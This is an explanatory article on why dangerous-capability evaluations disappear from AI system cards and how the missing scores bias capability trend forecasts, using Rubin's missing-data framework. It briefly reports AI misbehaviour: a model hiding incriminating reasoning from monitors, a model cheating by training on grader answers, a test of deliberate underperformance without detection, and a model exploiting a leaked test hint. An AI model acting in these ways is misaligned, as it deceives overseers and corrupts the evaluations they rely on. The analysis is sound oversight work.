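# Dropped dangerous capability evaluations: how missing scores affect capability trends

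## System cards, capability trends and the gaps in them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or automating AI research. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that reports its capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions.

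An evaluation that appears in one system card is often absent from the next. The series of scores for a capability across successive models then stops, sometimes just short of the level that matters. The developer may have dropped the evaluation because models had reached the maximum score, because it had found a better test or a fault in the old one, or because the result was unwelcome. Both the conclusions readers can draw about the missing score and any forecast based on the series depend on the reason.

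Developers follow no common standard for what a system card must contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for chemical and biological evaluations after finding little consistency in the detail that developers give. Its 28 criteria apply to each evaluation separately, so a report does not score lower for omitting an evaluation that the previous report included. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of nine AI providers, found that six publish safety comparisons between successive releases.

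### What a threshold is for

A virology test from the non-profit SecureBio has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78 per cent.

Whether 55.78 is alarming depends on the threshold, a score or capability level that the developer or an analyst treats as a sign of serious risk. Company policies describe the capability level in words. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and requires stronger safeguards for models with that rating. Someone then has to choose a test score to represent that level. For the virology test, OpenAI uses 31 per cent, roughly the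 score of the expert at the 80th percentile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the experts' average on the same test, 22.1 per cent. Both numbers are conventions, and a model that scored 25 per cent would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

McCaslin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold for test scores. A model that scores below a "rule out" threshold almost certainly lacks the capability of concern, while one that scores above a "rule in" threshold almost certainly has it. An easy test can help rule out a capability but be nearly useless for ruling it in. In their example, a score under 60 per cent is strong evidence against the capability, but a higher score is only some evidence for it and means the model needs further testing.

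### Why analysts fit trends

Safeguards take time to build, so a warning is late if it comes only when the dangerous model does. Analysts therefore plot the scores of successive models and fit a line or curve to estimate when scores will reach a threshold. Forecasting can also save time and money. Trials that measure how much a model helps real people can take months, while new models appear from week to week. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting harmful capability from cheap benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks) and reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast breaches a threshold.

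In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic plotted an index that combines many benchmarks and fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. Outsiders have less data, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assesses the same model using scores extracted from the card's PDF, with some acknowledged imprecision. It estimates the rate of improvement at about 2.66 times a reference rate, below its threshold of five times that rate.

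These fits are fragile even when no score is missing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compared the exponential trend fitted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with an S-shaped curve. The two give similar projections until about July 2026, after which the exponential keeps accelerating and the S-shaped curve levels off, so later projections depend on which curve is assumed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that models have come near the maximum score within months on many tests designed to challenge them for years, so the series are also short. With so few points, two missing recent scores matter a great deal to the fit.

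### Five kinds of gap

From outside, a hole in a series can look the same whatever produced it.

A score may be missing because the developer or an outside tester did not run the test. Britain's AI Security Institute had limited time with GPT-6 Astra and could not complete its agentic tests of whether the model could evade monitoring. In agentic tests, the model acts through tools over many steps. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that the tests were incomplete. No score exists in such cases, but someone could still produce one while the model remains available.

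A developer may instead have run the test without publishing the score. Anthropic stopped reporting research-automation tasks with scores bounded between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent generations of models, which suggests it was still running them. It wrote only that it had "omitted" certain biology tests, which could mean either that it did not run them or that it did not publish the scores. Databases of published results cannot show which happened, because they draw on the same documents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for interpreting evaluation reports, covers only what its builders can derive from the published record.

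Developers sometimes describe a result in words instead of giving a score. Two specialists probed Mythos Preview for help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic wrote that their qualitative findings mirrored those of its biology testers but gave no separate chemical rating. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that the two models "meet or exceed" the cybersecurity performance of Claude Mythos 5, which by itself sets a lower bound but provides no score.

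A changed test is harder to notice than a missing score, because a score still appears. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a public test on faulty laboratory protocols, and made them open-ended, which makes them harder. GPT-6 Astra's 41.36 per cent on that version therefore cannot be added to a series of multiple-choice scores. Developers may also change a test's size or marking. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public test, citing infrastructure constraints. It also corrected grading errors that had marked successful attempts as failures, and warned that its figures may not match those it had published before. A reader who skips the caption and plots the old and new scores together will see a trend that partly reflects the change in marking.

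Capability trends are also harder to measure when a model reaches a test's maximum score, even if the system card reports that score. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in all ten attempts at each, scoring 100 per cent. A much stronger model would have scored the same, so the result gives only a lower bound on Mythos Preview's ability.

### What there is to estimate

Y is a model's score on the evaluation, and R is 1 if the developer reported that score and 0 if not. Every release has a Y, even if nobody ran the test, because Y is the score the model would have got on the old test under the old conditions. The definition includes the conditions because they can change the score. On one programming task in the Mythos Preview card, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) and a 427-fold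 speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

In this notation, R = 0 both for a test that nobody ran and for a test whose result the developer withheld. R is also 0 when the developer reports a result only in words, though the words give a hint about Y. When a test is altered, R = 0 for the old version, and the new version has its own score. When a model reaches the test's ceiling, R = 1 and Y equals the maximum.

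A missing score (R = 0) must not be treated as a lack of capability (Y = 0), as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns. Treating it as a sign of danger would need a separate argument. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a reported-or-not indicator to public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which datasets to report on. In the statistical theory of missing data, the central question is whether the chance that a score is reported (R = 1) depends on Y.

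An analyst must also decide whether to estimate the missing score, Y, or the capability behind it. Y is definite, and anyone with access to the model could check it by running the test, but the policies are about the capability. The two can differ within a single run. OpenAI tests hands-on laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 per cent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as a success, the figure rose to 90 per cent, above the threshold. The adjusted figure is deliberately an upper bound, so the capability probably lies somewhere between the two figures.

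A dropped test is only one source of evidence about a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model's capability can be estimated from any subset of the benchmarks. Anthropic built its index on this method. A missing score only makes the estimate less precise, provided that the remaining tests are hard enough and the omission is unrelated to the result. The first condition was already harder to meet with Mythos Preview, because few of the benchmarks were difficult enough to match the model's capability, and its estimate became more uncertain.

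The choice of what to estimate matters most when the developer dropped a test as invalid. One of OpenAI's retired biology tests asked the model to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that exactly one did, but OpenAI found that some interim versions had worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Even a perfect estimate of the missing score would therefore mix skill in biochemistry with skill in reading variable names, which is not what people setting safeguards need to measure. The earlier scores may have the same fault, since a flaw like this has usually been present for some time before anyone finds it. An analyst who accepts that the test was invalid should question the old points on the trend as well as stop trying to estimate the new ones.

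### A constructed series

In a hypothetical example, a developer has made six releases, numbered 0 to 5. The first four scored 20, 31, 45 and 60 per cent on an evaluation with a threshold of 80 per cent. The system cards for releases 4 and 5 do not mention the evaluation.

A straight line through the raw percentages rises by 13.4 points per release and first exceeds 100 per cent at release 7, where it reaches 113 per cent. Analysts avoid this by fitting the line to logits instead. They first convert a score p, written as a fraction, into odds, p/(1−p). A score of 20 per cent has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a score of 60 per cent has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is zero at 50 per cent, negative below that and positive above it. Because it has no upper or lower limit, a straight line in logits always stays between 0 and 100 when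 converted back to percentages.

| Release | Score | Odds | Logit | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.25 | −1.386 | 19.9% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.45 | −0.800 | 31.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.82 | −0.201 | 45.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 59.9% |
| 4 | unreported | | | 73.1% |
| 5 | unreported | | | 83.1% |

In percentage points the reported scores rise by 11, then 14, then 15. In logits the steps are 0.586, 0.599 and 0.606, which is close to a straight line. Ordinary least squares, the method that makes the squared distances from the points to the line as small as possible, gives

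logit(Y) = −1.392 + 0.597 × release number.

In this fit, each release multiplies the odds of success by about 1.82. The line rises more slowly near the ceiling, gaining about 15 points between releases 2 and 3 but only about 4 between releases 6 and 7. A score of exactly 100 per cent has no finite logit, because calculating its odds means dividing by zero, so this fit could not include a result like the one on Cybench without adjustment. The scale also assumes that a model with no ability scores zero, but blind guessing on a test with four options per question would average 25 per cent.

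The line reaches the 80 per cent threshold (odds of 4, or a logit of 1.386) at 4.65, between releases 4 and 5. This suggests that release 4 fell short at about 73 per cent and release 5 crossed the threshold at about 83 per cent. Both figures are extrapolations from four scores, and the fit does not account for why the other two are missing. If release 4 scored seven points above the line, the developer crossed the threshold one release earlier than the trend implies. If release 5 scored four points below the line, no release has crossed the threshold yet.

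## Why evaluations disappear from system cards

In the constructed series, the developer might have had any of six reasons for leaving the evaluation out of the cards for releases 4 and 5. The evaluation may have become saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to the attainable maximum for it to distinguish between them. The developer may have switched to a test it prefers, found a defect in the old one, or changed the policy or threshold that the test served. It may also have wanted to save money and time, or disliked the result.

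Developers often say why they dropped an evaluation, and sometimes several reasons apply. OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they retired about a dozen evaluations in system cards published between April and September 2026.

### Saturation

In OpenAI's internal Capture the Flag test, a model gets a Linux machine with common hacking tools and must recover a hidden string, the "flag", by breaking into software or defeating encryption. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). OpenAI retired the test as saturated in the GPT-6 Astra system card that September.

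The test had already changed once under the same name. OpenAI had collected the first set of challenges years earlier, and models had come to solve most of them. For the July card, it switched to 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. OpenAI used this harder set in only one card. Any trend that starts from GPT-5.3-Codex on this set would be too steep, because the model failed some of the challenges by bad luck and would probably score higher on a second run.

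OpenAI retired CVE-Bench at the same time and for the same reason. This public benchmark tests whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, and OpenAI ran it without showing the model the source code. In July, OpenAI had described the GPT-5.6 models as slightly better on CVE-Bench than their predecessors and published the scores only in a chart.

A developer may keep using a test after it stops reporting the results as a measure of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes Monorepo-Bench, in which a model makes requested changes to software, among the tests of AI self-improvement. By July, OpenAI had dropped it from that group because it was becoming saturated. In September, OpenAI used it again to study whether GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing. That experiment compares deliberate failure with an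 ordinary run, so OpenAI probably has an unreported capability score for GPT-6 Astra on at least part of the test.

Anthropic was less specific in the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026. It omitted the chemical and biological tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already saturated, but did not name them. Readers have to compare the card with older ones to work out which tests were omitted, and even then they cannot be sure that every missing test was saturated.

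Anthropic gave more detail about its automated AI research tasks. It had used them to rule out the ability to speed up AI research, since a model that failed them lacked skills it would need. Mythos Preview did too well for the tasks to rule this out. Anthropic still published six results so that readers could compare models, and left out the tasks with scores bounded between 0 and 1. However, one of the six published results is also bounded, because it is a pass rate on a compiler-writing task. Mythos Preview scored 77.2 per cent on it, which left room for improvement and was below the 90 per cent that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic did not say how close the scores on the omitted tasks were to the maximum.

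OpenAI has also named two tests that it may retire next: the 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about errors in laboratory protocols that scientists wrote from their own practice. OpenAI suspected saturation because the best GPT-5.6 scores on both tests were lower than those of GPT-5.5, and it thought the difference might be noise. GPT-6 Astra scored only 48.44 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, so "saturated" here cannot simply mean that models answer nearly every question correctly. Such advance notice lets analysts look for other tests while OpenAI is still publishing the old scores.

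### Replacement

A developer may drop a working test because it expects another test to measure the same capability better. In VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended cyber evaluation, a model searched for unknown flaws in widely used software and tried to turn them into attacks. It could follow many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. GPT-5.6 Sol found credible flaws but never built a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was below Critical, the highest level in its risk policy.

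Two months later, OpenAI replaced VulnLMP with automated benchmarks and assessments led by its own experts. In one assessment, GPT-6 Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the public version. OpenAI rated the model Critical.

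Both the model and the procedure changed between the two cards. In July, OpenAI supervised and redirected the search. In September, the experts could intervene for safety but not offer ideas. Less guidance should make the task harder, which suggests that the improvement is real. But OpenAI reported no result for GPT-5.6 Sol on the new browser assessment, so nobody can measure the improvement there.

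GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can be compared directly on the automated benchmarks. OpenAI found that Astra succeeded at ten of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, which are modelled on its internal systems, and Sol succeeded at one. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges in at least one of four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7 per cent.

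Models already score at or near the maximum on some of the new benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser-engine flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI believes the model's memory of past vulnerabilities may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI has since built a version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends, on which Astra succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time.

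Replacing an evaluation can also make new results impossible to compare numerically with old ones. Anthropic dropped an automated set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio because expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, had superseded it. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview from 0 to 4 on how much it would help someone develop a weapon. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. These ratings may well be more informative than the old questions, but an analyst cannot add them to a series of percentage scores.

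### Defects in the test

Anthropic dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored. It did not say whether the faults had raised or lowered scores, but it said that this test and the others omitted from the biology section had played only a very limited role in its assessments of earlier models. It named no replacement, although the same system card introduces a new test of designing biological sequences, with results for four earlier Claude models.

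The flaw in OPQA, another of OpenAI's self-improvement tests, more clearly biases scores downward. On review, OpenAI found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so the highest attainable score is below 100 per cent. If a fifth of the problems on a test are unsolvable, a model has to solve all the others to score 80 per cent, which is the threshold in the constructed series.

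The two biology tests that OpenAI retired with GPT-6 Astra are the best documented cases, because OpenAI published final scores and explained the tests' flaws. Both tests concern biological design, a skill that could help an expert create a new pathogen. The first is the protein-binding test in which the name of a setting revealed that only one of the five candidates binds. In the second, a model designs DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins, and its designs are compared with those of Ledidi, a freely available program.

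| Model | Protein binding (threshold 30%) | DNA design (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.5% | 12.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 11.27% |

In the protein test, a model that knows that only one candidate binds would guess right one time in five. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gave each model four attempts per task and counted one success as a pass. With four independent guesses per task, a model with no knowledge of biochemistry would pass about 59 per cent of the tasks (1 − 0.8⁴), nearly double the threshold.

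The models in the table evidently benefited little from the hint, since their scores are close to zero. The flaw is a good reason to distrust a high score on this test, but it does not explain the fall from 7.6 per cent to 0.0. Refusals probably do not explain it either, because OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-6 Astra, without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and it also scored 0.0.

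The DNA test had a different weakness. OpenAI graded the sequences with BPNet, a family of neural networks that predict protein binding, rather than making the sequences in a laboratory and testing whether proteins bound to them. A model could therefore improve its score by learning BPNet's mistakes, and OpenAI expected this to become harder to distinguish from real skill. It wanted to focus on tests based on laboratory measurements.

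GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the DNA test is not strong evidence of a decline. Out of 550 tasks, the scores correspond to about 62 wins for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are independent, the gap of 2.4 percentage points is about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Scores across the whole series are nearly flat and far below the threshold.

In place of the two tests, OpenAI introduced three that use unpublished laboratory data. In the first, a model predicts how small changes affect SHP2, a human protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30, and the threshold is 0.60. In the second, a model identifies which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter. Astra scored 0.45 and Sol scored 0.43, and the threshold is 0.75. In the third, a model predicts mutations as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host. Lower scores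 are better on this test, and Astra did worse than Sol, scoring 12.58 to Sol's 11.35, with a threshold of 9.40. OpenAI set these thresholds after surveying 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary, so an analyst who starts a new trend series with these tests may see the thresholds change before the scores reach them.

### Changes of policy or threshold

A test can lose its purpose when a decision no longer depends on its result. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions required Anthropic to decide whether each model needed a particular level of safeguards, so its system cards focused on whether tests could rule a capability in or out. The new version puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. If a model passes a capability threshold but the necessary safeguards are in place, Anthropic may now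 give less detail about whether it passed.

This makes sense for deciding on safeguards, since a more exact score would not change the decision. But it may leave anyone following the trend with less detail above the threshold. Anthropic has not always used the option. It still reported Mythos Preview's score of 57.4 per cent on the virology test, far above the threshold of 22.1.

In AI research, decisions about whether a model has reached a policy threshold have already moved away from test scores. Anthropic wrote that it did not use the six published task results to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached its threshold for automated research. The main evidence was its staff's experience working with the model, including a survey of 18 people. One of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this kind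 of judgement is hard to show to outsiders.

OpenAI's two retired cyber tests, Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench, were also no longer useful for classifying its main models. OpenAI used them to assess whether a model was High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. It had treated its main models as High since GPT-5.3-Codex, so further scores were very unlikely to change that. However, OpenAI does not always drop the tests for a level once it treats a model as having reached it. It also treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, but still reports all four tests for that level.

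The retirements left another gap in the cybersecurity evaluations. In July, OpenAI ran ExploitBench and two similar benchmarks for information only, with no High or Critical threshold. By September they were part of its main cyber assessment, but OpenAI's descriptions of them gave no threshold score. An analyst can fit a trend to the new scores but has no published threshold to compare it with.

A policy change can remove a whole capability from system cards. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the High and Critical levels. The ratings in its 2026 system cards cover biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

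### Cost

Some evaluations take a lot of specialists' time. In one of Anthropic's trials, 12 biologists with doctorates each had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA with Mythos Preview's help. That is up to 192 hours of work to test one model, not counting grading. Because its human trials take so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used automated tests to check that the released version was comparable.

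Neither company gave cost as the reason for any of these retirements. Practical limits more often led companies to shrink a test than to drop it. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because it had trouble moving the benchmark to its own infrastructure. It also uses a "Lite" version of PostTrainBench, a test in which a model has to improve a smaller AI model through further training. This version covers 12 model-task combinations and allows five hours for each instead of ten.

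Developers also save effort by skipping a test when they can infer its result from others. When OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6 Luna in September, it did not run the harder biology tests for the Critical level. OpenAI explained that Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test, and Sol was itself below Critical. Readers can check much of this reasoning because the High-level scores are public.

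The inference is plausible but imperfect, because a model's rank on the easier tests does not determine its rank on the harder ones. GPT-6 Sol, released alongside Luna, scored about five percentage points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test but slightly above it on two of the four harder tests. To reach the Critical threshold on any of the harder tests, however, Luna would have had to score far higher than its rank on the easier tests suggests.

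### The retirements together

The table lists the main cases. "Not restated" means the developer did not repeat the old score when it dropped the test, so readers have to find it in an earlier card. "Overlap" means at least one model has results on both the retired test and its replacement.

| Evaluation | Last card with a score | Last score | Stated reason | Replacement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
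| Capture the Flag (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 96.7% | Saturated | ExploitBench and other cyber benchmarks | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CVE-Bench (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Shown in a chart | Saturated | ExploitBench and other cyber benchmarks | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| VulnLMP (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Described in words | Replaced | Cyber benchmarks and expert-led assessments | Yes for the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol |
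| Protein binding (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.0% | Better tests available; name of a setting gave a hint | Three tests using laboratory data | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| DNA design (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 11.27% | Better tests available; graded by a predictive model | Three tests using laboratory data | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| Monorepo-Bench (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not restated | Becoming saturated | Expanded self-improvement tests | Yes, GPT-5.5 |
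| OPQA (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not restated | Some problems unsolvable | Expanded self-improvement tests | Yes, GPT-5.5 |
| Cyber range (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not restated | None | None named | None |
| Unnamed biology and chemistry tests (Anthropic) | Before Mythos Preview | Not restated | Saturated by Claude Opus 4.5 | None named | None |
| Creative biology (Anthropic) | Before Mythos Preview | Not restated | Superseded | Expert red teaming | None shown |
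| Computational biology tasks (Anthropic) | Before Mythos Preview | Not restated | Concerns about tasks and scoring | None named | None |
| Bounded AI research tasks (Anthropic) | Before Mythos Preview | Not restated | No longer separate recent models | None named | None |

Most of the evaluations OpenAI retired overlapped with newer ones, partly because it ran several of the new cyber benchmarks in July, before it dropped the old ones. It also published final scores for the two biology tests, whereas Anthropic published none for the tests it omitted.

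A shared model isn't enough to make scores comparable, because a replacement evaluation can change too. Between July and September, OpenAI changed the scoring of ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly. It also improved the grading of another benchmark after finding that the public version could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw. Comparisons of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on these benchmarks should therefore use the September figures for both models.

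### Omissions without a stated reason

Comparing successive cards reveals further gaps. In April, OpenAI listed CVE-Bench, VulnLMP and a "Cyber range" test, which uses a simulated network where a model can practise attacks. In July, OpenAI kept the first two but left out the cyber range, with no explanation in the cyber section.

An outside result partly fills this gap. The July card includes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on its own cyber ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The cyber capability section of September's GPT-6 Astra card has no range results from the institute, so the substitute series also stops.

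Results from other outside testers also appear in some system cards and not in others. OpenAI's April card included biology and cyber evaluations by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the corresponding sections of the July card contain neither. Leaving them out may not have been OpenAI's decision, since an outside tester can run out of time, lack access or choose to publish elsewhere.

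Other gaps appear within a single family of models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported results for all five of its current self-improvement tests. When it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card 19 days later, it reported results for only two, which covered debugging research experiments and writing efficient low-level code. It left out the tests of training small language models, improving existing models and solving machine-learning competition problems, as well as SRE-Bench. OpenAI gave no reason for these omissions, though it had explained why Luna did not take the harder biology tests.

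The reported size of a test can also change from one card to the next. In July OpenAI said the virology test had 350 questions, and in September it said 322. It may have removed 28 questions or corrected the count. Also in July, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved seven of 11 long attack scenarios. In the September comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the same model's score was six of ten. One scenario had apparently been dropped, possibly one that the model had solved.

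### Unwelcome results

The remaining reason is that the developer ran the test, saw the score and left it out because of what it showed. A high score might require the company to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. A low score might embarrass the company or suggest that something had gone wrong in training or testing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave this reason for any retirement in the table, but a company that hid a result would have little incentive to say so. Confirmation would have to come from internal records, a member of staff or an outsider who ran the same test on the same model.

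Both companies do publish some results that reflect badly on their models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on its AI research tasks, including training on the answers the grader used. These disclosures are some evidence of openness, but they don't prove that the companies left nothing else out.

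Timing sometimes makes this explanation less likely. OpenAI wrote that it was working on replacements for the two biology tests before it began testing GPT-6 Astra. If so, Astra's scores were not the reason for the change. OpenAI also published those scores, so dropping the tests did not hide them.

High scores are harder to interpret because a score near the maximum can also be above a danger threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7 per cent on Capture the Flag was both near the maximum and above the threshold for High capability. OpenAI had already accepted the High rating, so it had little to gain from hiding later scores. But suppose that release 4 in the constructed series actually scored 88 per cent, eight points above the threshold. The developer could, with some justification, describe the evaluation as nearly saturated and drop it from the card. Readers would then see a series that ends at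 60 per cent and would not know that the model had crossed the threshold.

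## When a missing score can be ignored

An analyst who fits a line to the four reported scores in the constructed series and uses it to predict releases 4 and 5 is ignoring why the developer stopped reporting. Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gave general conditions under which ignoring the reason is harmless.

### Three stories of the same gap

Suppose the staff who run the evaluation were too busy with other work in the weeks before both releases, and the developer shipped the models without running the test.

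Or suppose the developer's rule is to retire any test once a published score reaches 60 per cent. Release 3 scored 60, so the developer dropped the test before release 4.

Or suppose the developer ran the test on both new models, found that each scored above the 80 per cent threshold, and withheld the results.

Readers of the system cards see the same thing in every case: 20, 31, 45 and 60 per cent, then nothing. The missing scores differ. To see by how much, assume that the fitted line is correct and that scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. Release 4 would then land between 67 and 79 per cent about two times in three. (The four reported scores lie much closer to the line than this, but real series are rougher.)

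| Story | Reported scores | Chance that release 4 exceeds 80% | Median for release 4 | Median for release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had no time | 20, 31, 45, 60 | 10% | 73% | 83% |
| Rule retires the test at 60% | 20, 31, 45, 60 | 10% | 73% | 83% |
| Scores above 80% withheld | 20, 31, 45, 60 | 100% | 82% | 84% |

The time shortage and the 60 per cent rule lead to the same predictions. The rule depends on release 3's score, but that score is already in the data, so knowing about the rule adds nothing. Knowing that the developer withheld scores above 80 per cent is much more informative, because that decision depends on the missing score itself.

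### The definitions

Here Y and R cover all six releases, so the reporting pattern in the constructed series is r = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The reported scores are y_obs and the unreported ones are y_mis. φ describes the developer's reporting habits, such as how often its staff run out of time. The definitions all concern the probability P(R = r | y_obs, y_mis, φ), the chance of this pattern given all six scores and φ.

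Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if this probability is the same for every possible set of six scores. For example, suppose staff run out of time before each release with probability q, independently of the scores and of other releases. The probability of the pattern is then (1 − q)⁴q², whatever the six scores are.

Scores are missing at random (MAR) if, with the reported scores held fixed, the probability of this pattern of missing scores is the same for every possible value of the unreported ones. Under the 60 per cent rule, that probability is 1 if releases 0 to 2 scored below 60 and release 3 scored 60 or more, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the unreported scores of releases 4 and 5, so they are missing at random. The name is misleading, because scores can be MAR even when a fixed rule determines which ones are missing.

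Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that they are missing depends on their values, even when the reported scores are held fixed. For example, a developer that withholds every score above 80 per cent, and no others, will leave out the scores for releases 4 and 5 only if both are above 80.

*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) documented that statisticians have used the term in two senses. Rubin's original condition has to hold only for the pattern of missing scores and the reported scores that actually occurred. Seaman and colleagues read the standard textbook by Roderick Little and Rubin as requiring the condition to hold for every pattern and every set of scores that could have occurred.

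The difference matters for a developer that would withhold any score above 80 per cent but has never had one. It has published every score, so its data are MAR in Rubin's original sense. They are not MAR in the broader sense, because the developer would have withheld a high enough score. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle once disagreed in print about a similar example because they were using different definitions.

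### How the reporting process drops out

The likelihood is the probability of the data, treated as a function of the unknown parameters. Let θ stand for the parameters of the score trend: its intercept, slope and scatter. The analyst's data consist of the four scores and the pattern of reporting, and their likelihood is

L(θ, φ) = ∫ f(y_obs, y_mis | θ) × P(r | y_obs, y_mis, φ) dy_mis

Here f is the probability density of the scores. The integral runs over every value the unreported scores might have had. If the scores are MAR, the reporting term does not change with y_mis, so it can move outside the integral:

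L(θ, φ) = P(r | y_obs, φ) × f(y_obs | θ)

The slope now appears only in the second factor, which is the likelihood of the four reported scores alone. The first factor is (1 − q)⁴q² if staff ran out of time and 1 under the 60 per cent rule. The analyst can therefore estimate the trend without knowing q or which of the two explanations is true.

This doesn't work if the developer withheld scores above 80 per cent. The reporting term is then zero unless both missing scores exceed 80, and the likelihood becomes

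L(θ) = f(y_obs | θ) × P(Y₄ > 80% and Y₅ > 80% | y_obs, θ)

The second factor is larger for steeper trends, so an analyst who leaves it out will tend to underestimate the slope.

Rubin also required the parameters for scores and for reporting to be "distinct", meaning that the value of one does not restrict the value of the other. In a Bayesian analysis, this means that the priors for θ and φ must be independent. Suppose a developer knows from its training plans how fast its models will improve and, before testing anything, decides to retire early the evaluations on which it expects the fastest progress. Its decision does not depend on any particular unreported score, so the scores can still be MAR. But early retirement is evidence of a steep slope, and an analyst who ignores the gap loses that evidence.

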